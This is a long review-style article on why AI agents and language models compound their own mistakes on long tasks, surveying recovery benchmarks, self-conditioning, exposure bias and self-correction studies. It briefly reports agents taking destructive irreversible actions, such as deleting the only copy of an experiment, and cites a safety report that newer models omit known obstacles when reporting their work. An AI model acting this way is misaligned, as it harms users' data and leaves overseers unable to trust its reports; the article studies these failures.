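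w = 0.404w + 0.030(1 − w),

because every wrong step follows either a wrong step or a correct one. Solving for w gives 0.030/0.626, or 4.8%.

| | Software | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average streak of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average stretch of correct steps | 33 steps | 19 steps |
| Share of wrong steps, calculated | 4.8% | 11.2% |
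| Share of wrong steps, counted | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The calculated and counted shares agree well, but this shows only that the paper's figures are consistent with one another. The two shares would agree for almost any long record of steps, even one that the two-state model described poorly. The average streak length doesn't depend on the model either, though an average can hide a few very long streaks.

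The paper reports that, compared with a correct step, a wrong step makes the next one nearly 14 times more likely to be wrong in software tasks and 11 times more likely in command-line tasks. Differences between easy and hard tasks inflate both ratios. In the command-line tasks, 1,022 of the 1,851 runs contain no wrong steps. These runs account for more than half of the correct steps, which lowers the error rate after a correct step.

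If we leave out runs without a wrong step and assume the rest are of average length, the ratio falls to about 6.5 for software tasks and about 4 for command-line tasks. These estimates are rough. Choosing only runs that contain a mistake raises the error rate after correct steps, which lowers the ratio, while differences in difficulty among the remaining runs still inflate it. Some of the clustering may also come from counting one mistake several times, since a hopeless plan that takes three commands to carry out can produce three wrong steps.

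Whatever the true ratio, the streaks of wrong steps are too short to explain why agents fail. Under the two-state model, a command-line agent's chance of a wrong step is 11.4% ten steps after a mistake, almost the ordinary rate. Runs usually last long enough for this to happen. In the benchmark that the paper draws from these runs, failed command-line runs average 35 steps, and the first mistake comes around step 12. Yet 81% of command-line runs with a mistake fail. In about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, annotators labeled the last step correct.

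A run can fail even when most of its steps are labeled correct, because annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time. A sensible action counts as correct even if it is based on a false belief or performed on a damaged file. This is close to the contaminated state in Wang and colleagues' model, where the agent may not be making any new errors but an earlier one is still in place.

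False beliefs probably account for many of the lasting failures. Errors of reasoning and planning make up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified each mistake as new or a consequence of an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. In a typical sequence, an agent might therefore make a wrong assumption about which tools are installed, then many steps later run commands that fail because of it.

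Damage is the other likely cause, but it can't explain much of the 779 failures, because an audit of all the runs found only 65 unsafe actions. Three-quarters of these were irreversible, and annotators had labelled 54% of the steps involved as correct. The paper gives the example of an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. That run still counted as solved. In another run, the agent deleted the installed packages it was working with.

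Less obvious damage, such as a bad edit, may be far more common. In a May 2026 study, Microsoft researchers tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on long document assignments. The models corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content, according to Futurism's *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something That's Going to Make Their Bosses*. An agent that continues from a corrupted document can produce a wrong result even if every later step is correct.

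### Repairing errors one at a time

Recovery looks more common when a study counts individual repairs. ReInBench, the dataset from *When to Intervene?*, contains 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors. The desktop runs use tasks from OSWorld, which covers browsers, office programs and other applications, and agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The web runs use a single agent built on GPT-5. Two language models proposed the errors, and three researchers checked them.

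In one web task, an agent searching for flights clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA". It recognises the problem at the next step, and three steps later it reopens the airline's site to restart the search. This counts as a recovery in the dataset, even if the agent later books the wrong flight. An agent can also recover without showing that it recognised the error, for instance by leaving a pointless loop between two product pages. Of the 725 repaired errors, 172 had no identifiable moment of recognition.

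Agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in the desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in the web tasks. The difference is weak evidence that errors are harder to repair on websites, because the two sets of runs used different models and different software around them. The web records also lack screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some repairs.

When agents repaired an error, they usually did so quickly. Half of the repaired errors lasted no more than two steps in the desktop tasks and no more than three in the web tasks, which fits the short streaks in the step-by-step data. The slowest repair took 78 steps. These figures exclude errors that agents never repaired, so they don't measure how long errors last overall.

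Newer models repaired more of their desktop errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%. On tasks where all three made errors, the figures were 43.8%, 52.7% and 64.4%, so the difference between the two Claude models isn't due only to which tasks they got wrong. They may still have made different errors on the same task, and a model that makes fewer errors could be left with ones that are easier or harder to repair.

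Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none. Partial repair may help more than these figures suggest. A partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, while a run with no repairs may contain only one, so the partly repaired runs are likely to be on harder tasks.

The other two completion rates also show that repairing errors is only loosely connected to success. A fifth of the runs succeeded with no error repaired, so some errors can't have mattered much. Two-fifths failed even though the agent had repaired every error the annotators marked. Those agents may have run out of steps or made errors that nobody marked.

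In the dataset, after an agent had repaired one error in a task, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The paper presents this as a sign that experience helps, but a simpler explanation is that some types of error are easier to repair than others. Every pair of errors in the comparison begins with one that the agent repaired, so later errors of the same type belong to a type it can evidently handle. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often agents repair each type of error the first time they make it.

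### Giving an agent its own failed run

Hu and colleagues ran a controlled test of how agents recover from their own errors. They combined tasks from MyPCBench, which simulates an office computer with 17 applications, so that the result of one task feeds into another. The agent has to get facts from its earlier work that the original instructions would have supplied, so a mistake in one task can affect later ones. A typical combined task takes an efficient agent an estimated 85 to 150 steps.

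Hu and colleagues took 619 failed runs from six agents that attempted these tasks. In each run they located the root cause, which they define as the earliest action that the agent didn't undo and without which it could still have solved the task. Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes before that point. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at up to six moments in each run, from immediately after the root cause to 25 steps later, which produced 2,250 starting points.

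The agent that had made the error continued from each starting point, with the recorded history presented as its own and no warning that anything was wrong. It had up to 100 more steps and three attempts. The main measure is the share of starting points from which at least one of the three attempts completed the task.

| Agent | Starting points | Completed, range over the six moments | Single attempts that passed, error recognised | Single attempts that passed, error not recognised |
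|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 18.9–25.5% | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.4–23.1% | 27.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 0–7.7% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 2.3–6.4% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 0–0.9% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 0–1.2% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Averaged over the six agents, attempts passed 15.6% of the time when the agent recognised the inherited error and 12.2% when it didn't. Every agent did better when it recognised the error, but the difference is small, and the errors that agents recognise may be easier to fix. An agent counts as recognising the error only if it questioned the earlier work in its first three passages of reasoning, so one that became suspicious later counts as unaware.

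The two sets of percentages in the table can't be compared directly because they were scored differently. GPT 5.5 passes about a third of its single attempts, yet completes the task from at most a quarter of its starting points when given three attempts, even though extra attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success. A program checked the final result of each single attempt, while a language model scored the best of three against a list of requirements. That model appears to be somewhat strict. In a check on 80 tasks, it failed five that human judges passed, and passed none that they failed. The 25.5% ceiling therefore comes from a demanding measure, and GPT 5.5 may be able to finish more of these tasks than that.

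The test also selects errors that are hard to recover from. A root cause is by definition an action that the agent never undid, so each agent is tested only on errors it has already failed to recover from once, and the errors it noticed and fixed on its first attempt are left out. This matters most for the strongest agents. GPT 5.5 contributed 69 starting points and OpenCUA-72B contributed 683. If the agents all attempted the same tasks, as the paper's procedure implies, GPT 5.5 probably failed far less often, and its starting points are the few errors it couldn't handle. It could have a low completion rate on those and still have a high recovery rate overall.

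For the same reason, the results can't be used to rank agents by their ability to recover. Hu and colleagues report that Kimi-K3 recognised between 7.8% and 18.5% of its inherited errors, depending on the moment, while OpenCUA-72B, a much weaker agent, recognised between 14.1% and 26.1%. They conclude that success from a clean start doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will recognise its errors. But each agent was judging its own errors, and a weaker agent's errors may be more obvious.

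These results also aren't comparable with the agents' clean-start scores on the original MyPCBench tasks, which are much easier. A capable agent needs only 20 to 45 steps for most of them. GPT 5.5 completes 85.0% of the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 68.9% and Kimi-K3 66.9%, again with three attempts each. GPT 5.5's drop from 85.0% to 25.5% therefore can't be attributed to poor recovery alone. Measuring the recovery gap would require clean-start scores on the combined tasks, which the paper doesn't report.

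The study best documents how long an error can stay hidden. The median delay between the root cause and its first explicit sign was 17 steps. In 60% of the cases where a sign appeared, it came only at the final step. In one task, the user asks for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. Kimi-K3 fails to open the order history at step 3 and continues without it, and the error becomes evident only at step 43, when the agent reports that it has finished. In another, EvoCUA-32B has to order a trophy for each category on a list. It miscounts the ten categories as nine, but every step after that is reasonable, and it orders nine trophies in a purchase that can't be undone.

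Some lasting errors are visible on the screen, however. EvoCUA-32B once tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The screen showed an empty prompt, but the agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps. Streaks this long can occur even when the average is two steps. Nothing had been damaged, and the agent only had to type the command again. It failed to recover because it never checked its false belief against the screen.

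Hu and colleagues also found signs that recovery gets harder as more steps pass after an error. Four agents completed some tasks when they started 20 steps after the root cause, and all four had a lower completion rate when they started 25 steps after it. A possible explanation is that the agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so at the later starting point they could see the error's symptoms but no longer its cause. The evidence is weak. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 7.7% to zero, and 7.7% could be a single success in 13 attempts. The two groups of starting points also come from partly different runs, because the later group includes only errors that had not yet become apparent. In other work on these tasks, Hu and colleagues trained a model on successful repairs, and it recovered more often.

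### The newest models

None of the three studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, which do better on long tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test with tasks that often take hundreds of steps, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Higher scores could come from making fewer mistakes or from recovering better, and the total scores don't show how much each contributes.

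Some evidence shows how the newest models behave when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give a recovery rate. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the two models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A model that omits a known obstacle has recognised the problem but not overcome it, and the omission makes it harder for a person to step in and fix it.

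## Why does one mistake make the next more likely?

An agent's next step is several times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one, even after a rough adjustment for task difficulty. There are three common explanations. The model may be imitating its context, including the mistakes. Its training may never have shown it how to recover from a mistake. Or the training that makes it sound like an expert may also make it trust what it has already written. All three could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

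### Imitating the mistakes in the context

A mistake in a text is evidence that more mistakes will follow. Suppose 95% of pupils are careful and get 1% of the lines on a worksheet wrong, while the other 5% are careless and get 20% wrong. Before reading a worksheet, a teacher should expect about 2% of its lines to be wrong. If the first line is wrong, the pupil is about equally likely to be careful or careless, and the chance that the next line is wrong rises to 11%. A language model that makes the same prediction while writing the worksheet becomes more likely to make another mistake, because it writes what it predicts.

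A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They tested for it with a running sum, a task in which every step is easy. The model gets a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it is given a word and has to look up the number, add it to the total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both is 57. Models did either step, looking up or adding, almost perfectly on its own. But when seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had to answer without writing out any working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns.

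Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The longer context alone could have caused this. To test that, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, had nearly perfect accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were not protected from this. The paper reports that self-conditioning increases with size, although a model that scores near 100% on a clean history also has more accuracy to lose.

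Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is the downside of a useful ability, learning from examples in the context. Larger models do this better, whether the examples are good or bad. An incidental finding supports the idea that models copy what they see. When earlier turns contained only answers, Gemma 3 models stopped writing out their working, even though the instructions told them to include it.

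When Qwen3 models ran as reasoning models, with "thinking" switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to favour completing the task over continuing the text. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped, because the models then worked through each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which gives some support to the second explanation. A model that ignores the earlier totals presumably has to add up the whole list again, so it avoids the mistakes in its context but doesn't correct them.

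Even with ordinary chain of thought, Gemma 3 models made more mistakes as the error rate in their history rose. The history in this test included flawed working, which the researchers had to generate with a program. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model might react differently to artificial working.

The researchers also tried two remedies that need no training. One was telling the model to recheck the previous total before each addition. Gemma 3 models did better in the early turns but then collapsed sooner, because the checks filled up their context. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Trimming the history worked better. The fewer recent turns Gemma 3 12B was given, the longer it kept going. But a running sum is an ideal case for trimming because the model needs only the last total and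 the new word, while most long tasks also depend on something from much earlier.

It's uncertain how much of this carries over to real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues used other researchers' notes on failed runs to estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are loose because they include agents that kept repeating a mistake or misjudged their progress, which a false belief could also cause without any imitation.

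### A wrong value is not a worse step

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, kept a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it wrote a running count and either copied a code and added two numbers or reported that the code had come up before. In 20 runs, the count was right at all 8,000 steps, and copying and adding errors stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step. The model clearly got worse only at recognizing repeated codes, where its error rate rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

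Self-conditioning can't fully explain that rise, because the rise also appeared when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. The evidence is thin, with five late errors on each of the two machines. Still, it suggests that a model can get worse over a long task even without earlier mistakes to imitate. The model increasingly reported new codes as repeats, perhaps because it had so many old ones to confuse them with.

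Serval then raised the count in one of the model's own lines by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later, because the model kept correctly adding 1 to a wrong value. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark all of those later steps as correct. The altered count had not made the model more error-prone, so better accuracy on each step wouldn't have helped.

Stating the right value did help. When a line with the true count came before every new record, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. A single reminder was less dependable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each record kept disrupting the count, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, four then kept the right count until the end, and five never got it right again. These results come from one small model and a very simple count, and the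 reminders came from a program that knew the answer.

### When thinking doesn't help

A full wrong solution gives a model much more to imitate than a wrong total does. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check it and then write a new one. On 132 graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 58% when it saw only the question to 36% when it also saw a wrong solution, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 58% to 34%. The strongest closed models were much less affected. On four sets of competition problems, Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four percentage points after one wrong solution, and GPT-5 at most six.

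These losses are consistent with the stable accuracy of Qwen3's thinking mode on the running sum, where the models could ignore the earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues' prompt instead made the models read the wrong solution closely. Thinking seems to protect a model more when the model works from the original question than when it starts from the mistake.

### Training that never shows recovery

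During most of its training, a model predicts each token from correct text, so even after a wrong guess, its next prediction starts from the right token. When the model writes an answer, it has to continue from its own guesses, including any wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the idea to supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model imitates example texts, and concludes that "the model never learns to recover from failure".

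The problem is older than language models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* retells a story from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. In 2009, Carnegie Mellon graduate student Stéphane Ross tried to teach a program to play the racing game SuperTuxKart by having it copy Ross's driving. Ross mostly stayed near the middle of the track, so the program had no examples of how to get back from the edge. A small swerve put it in an unfamiliar position, where it was more likely to swerve again, until it left the road.

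Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. If a program makes a mistake on a fraction e of steps in situations the expert encounters, it can make up to about eT² extra mistakes on average over T steps of acting by itself. The square arises because the program has T chances to slip, and each slip can spoil all the steps that follow. If a slip spoiled only its own step, the average would be eT.

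| Average number of mistakes, at e = 0.001 | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each slip affects only its own step (eT) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The first slip spoils every later step | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Ross and Bagnell's upper bound (eT²) | 10 | 40 |

In the middle row, the program has a 9.5% chance of slipping within 100 steps, and a slip spoils about 51 steps on average. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

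The remedy is for the expert to correct the learner in situations that the learner's own actions lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this into an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The program first imitates the expert. It then acts by itself while the expert records the right action at each step, and it trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the average number of extra mistakes is at most about uTe plus a constant, where u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to get back on track, u is about 3, and uTe in the 100-step example is about 0.3 mistakes.

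The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because e now measures mistakes in the learner's own situations. Some of these may be harder than anything the expert runs into, so e could be well above 0.001. DAgger can teach a program to steer back onto the road, but some mistakes, such as sending a message, can't be undone even by an expert. In those cases u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

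The equivalent for language models is on-policy training, which uses text the model itself has written. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes one form, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies the target for every token. The same logic may explain why Wu and colleagues' training on planted errors carried over so poorly to natural ones. Their models practised recovering from errors that a program had inserted rather than from their own.

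### How far the squared bound applies

The squared bound is on the number of wrong steps, but a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. The chance of making at least one mistake is at most eT, or 10% in the 100-step example, however many wrong steps follow. The statistical distance between a student model's solutions and its teacher's can't exceed the chance that the two diverge at some step, so it also grows no faster than eT. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a squared worst case for this distance, which is looser than necessary. The squared bound matters more for agents, because every additional wrong step can do damage.

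Later theory weakens the bound in another way. Ross and Bagnell take e as given, while Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask how small e becomes after training on a given number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more information, so e can shrink as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues assume that the program can match the expert exactly, uses the same rule at every step, and trains with the loss normally used for language models. If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, even without DAgger. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks needed no more demonstrations than shorter ones. Simplified tests with language models gave broadly the same result.

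Language models use the same weights at every position. Without this sharing, total error can still grow with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves this for a general class of tasks, even when the learner may consult the expert it imitates as it acts. But human writers don't always continue a text in the same way. Foster and colleagues find that when experts vary like this, squared growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable.

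A language model also probably can't match its target exactly, since the target is something like all the text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can build up with length again when the match is inexact. Even if the architecture can represent a good model, training on next-token prediction may find one whose error, measured as a squared distance between distributions, is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. This holds for any training objective that adds up losses token by token, including those that DAgger-like methods use. Methods that avoid the problem exist in principle, but they take too much computation to be practical.

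The theory therefore doesn't settle whether exposure bias is a serious problem for language models. The claim that their training data contains no examples of recovery is also exaggerated. Web text includes plenty of people correcting themselves, and the models that Silver and colleagues tested sometimes fixed planted errors without special training. The claim is more accurate for fine-tuning on polished solutions.

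Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that training on correct text can also fail before any errors compound. Imagine a map on which five roads leave a central town and only one leads to the destination. The model has to write out the route, town by town. During training it sees the correct first town, after which it only has to follow the road. It therefore learns to follow roads but not to choose the right one, which is the only step that requires looking ahead. On a new map, it picks a road at random and follows it without error, so it reaches the destination only about 20% of the time. The same kind of model can learn the task if it writes the route backwards from the destination, because then every step only involves following a road.

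Such a model fails after a wrong first step even though that step doesn't make any later step worse. This failure may be hard to distinguish from self-conditioning, since both produce answers that begin and end badly. The difference is that if a model with this problem starts again, it can only make another random guess at the first step.

### Trusting its own inventions

In *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, the blogger nostalgebraist traces the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The argument begins with predicting human text, which gives a model constant practice in drawing inferences from what it reads, because each part of a text can contain new information about the world. For example, if a Princeton physics professor calls an unfamiliar method the state of the art, a reader can infer that the professor will keep treating it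 as the best, and that it probably is.

A model's own text gives it no new information about the world. If the model writes a claim it had no reason to believe, treating that claim as evidence can only mislead it. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and happens to write it down. Its estimate should stay at 30%. If the model instead treats the sentence as a report from a source that is right 60% of the time, the estimate rises to 39%. With a source that is right 95% of the time, the estimate rises to 89%.

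Training an assistant makes this worse, nostalgebraist argues, because it teaches the model to write like an ideal expert, who is a highly reliable source. It also makes the model less likely to write "I was wrong", because a real expert would have got the answer right the first time. The training examples don't naturally counteract this. An annotator only needs to know the truth to show a model how to answer correctly, but also has to know what the model knows to show it when to admit ignorance.

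The post contains no experiment to support this argument. One commenter asked whether the argument needs the part about expertise, since good writing of any kind rarely contains self-corrections. Another pointed to a published example in which o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, began to state a fact it hadn't worked out yet, then went back to work it out. This suggests the habit isn't permanent, but it doesn't show where the habit comes from.

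Some evidence is consistent with this argument but does not test it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered yes or no immediately, then supported wrong answers with false claims, such as an incorrect factorisation. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. The first answer had evidently led the models to make claims that they could otherwise identify as false. But imitating human writing would have the same effect, because people usually follow an answer with reasons for it.

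A better test is to compare the same model before and after it is trained to be an assistant. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this for three models, but with opinions rather than errors. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then a different question about the same subject. Armstrong set the first answer to no, then to yes, and measured how much the probability of a yes to the second question changed.

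| Model | Average change before assistant training | Average change after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 points | 17 points |
| Mistral 7B | 15 points | 9 points |

If assistant training generally made models trust their own statements more, all three changes should have grown, but only one did. However, this is not a fair test of nostalgebraist's argument, because the prompt asked the models to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey, which removes the expert voice. That voice may well matter: in a later version of Qwen3-4B, a first answer of yes made a second yes more likely for only 12% of question pairs under the survey prompt, but for 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. Of the six models Armstrong tested this way, only that one showed a reversal in the internal mechanism that uses the earlier answer.

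### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations disagree about several things that researchers can observe:

| Observation | Imitation | Lack of practice at recovery | Trust in its own expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mistakes resemble the old ones | Expected | Not especially | Expected |
| A warning that the earlier text is wrong removes the harm | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
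| Unusual text without mistakes also does harm | Not expected | Expected | Not expected |
| A model suffers more after it becomes an assistant | Not expected | Depends on the examples | Expected |

New mistakes resemble old ones. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. Each attempt is a sequence of operations, so the distance between two attempts can be measured by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. After seeing a wrong attempt, models produced attempts closer to it than the ones they produced from a clean start. If unfamiliar input were the only problem, there would be no particular reason to expect the same kind of mistake again.

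Warning models about a mistake helps surprisingly little. Cheng and colleagues told the models that the solution in the prompt was wrong and that they shouldn't copy its answer. Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests, and on the Game of 24 the new attempts still resembled the wrong one. This suggests that models imitate the mistake rather than trust it, since a model has no reason to trust a solution it has been told is wrong. It's weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's argument in particular, because the wrong solution was presented as part of the request, not as the model's own words.

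If a model weighs its earlier answers as evidence, it should resist one that contradicts something it knows well. Nam and colleagues compared accuracy on each question with and without planted mistakes in the model's earlier turns. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so the weak overall relationship described earlier hides large differences between models. For the small model Gemma 2 9B, the correlation fell from 0.30 after two planted mistakes to about zero after ten. Repeated mistakes seem to overwhelm what that model knows, which looks more like copying than weighing evidence, although the correlation would also disappear if accuracy had dropped to near zero on every question.

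Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because text without mistakes can also cause errors. Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, and although that text contained no wrong counts, it disrupted the count in all 20 runs of 400 steps. Von Recum and colleagues also lowered accuracy by rewording correct reasoning. Both results fit the idea that models cope badly with contexts unlike those in their training, but distraction could explain the first, and the loss of words that prompt the model to check its work could explain the second.

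The evidence from model size is mixed. If errors build up because a model is too limited to match its target, as in Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis, larger models should suffer less. On the running sum, larger models coped better with long, error-free histories, but not with errors in the history. We would expect this if models imitate their earlier errors, because larger models are better at picking up patterns. On current evidence, imitation is the best-supported explanation for why one mistake leads to similar ones, while lack of practice may explain why ordinary models do so little to counteract this tendency.

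The role of assistant training is the least certain part. A direct test would give the same models the running-sum task with rewritten histories, before and after that training, and vary whether the prompt asks for an expert or a beginner. A similar experiment could help explain the protection that Qwen3's thinking mode provides, by leaving the earlier reasoning in the context, including its mistakes. If accuracy then fell, the protection would have come from hiding the reasoning; otherwise, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause.

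## Do models notice their own mistakes, and does noticing help?

In 2023, asking a language model to check its work usually made its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

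Accuracy can drop like this even if the model detects some of its errors. Suppose a model answers a share A of the questions correctly, and a review corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − A)f − As, so the review helps only if f/s is greater than A/(1 − A), which is about 21 at 95.5% accuracy. GPT-4 got only nine of the 200 problems wrong, so even a review that fixed all nine would have lowered its accuracy if it had spoiled ten of the other 191.

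Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, picked the right step or correctly reported no mistake 53% of the time. People with no special expertise almost always agreed on where the mistake was. When PaLM 2 started again from just before the labelled mistake, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when it started again from a random step.

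The paper's title overstates models' ability to correct mistakes. The procedure deleted the faulty step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 try again until it wrote something different. PaLM 2 therefore never had to deal with an error in its context, yet most of its wrong answers stayed wrong. Still, the experiment shows that knowing where a mistake is helps.

Small models can now find these mistakes about as well as GPT-4 did. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, locates 52% of the mistakes in the same collection. The two models' scores aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts differed and GPT-4's score includes solutions without a mistake. However, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models fail to locate errors in students' solutions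 even when they can see a correct solution.

Reasoning models check their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight of them did after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of their rechecks confirmed the answer they already had, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures understate how well the models correct themselves, since many first answers were right and the count leaves out mistakes that a model fixes before reaching a first answer. But the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would presumably be more useful.

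More reasoning doesn't necessarily provide new evidence. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's immediate answers with its answers after a full chain of thought, and found that the reasoning often led to the same wrong answer. If the model lacks the knowledge it needs, reasoning probably won't supply it.

### The same mistake in a user's message

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't, or because it never tries. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same wrong text either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in a message from the user. In one example, the mistake is 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrects the answer to 2 when the mistake is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when the mistake is in its own reply.

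Tsui tested 14 open models that aren't reasoning models. The table shows how often they ended up with the right answer, on average:

| Source of the mistakes | Mistake in the model's reply | Same mistake in the user's message | Mistake in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, altered answers | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| GSM8K, errors written by GPT-4.1 | 18% | 88% | 80% |
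| Harder mathematics, real errors by language models | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Tsui calls the difference a "blind spot" and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the reply ÷ accuracy with the mistake in the user's message).

For GSM8K, this is 1 − 18/88, or about 79%. The average over all models and tests is 64.5%, which means that models lost nearly two-thirds of the accuracy they had when the same error came from the user. It is not the share of their own errors that they missed.

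Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over the three tests rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with thinking on. These models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of the planted errors. But the tests contain only wrong answers, so they can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

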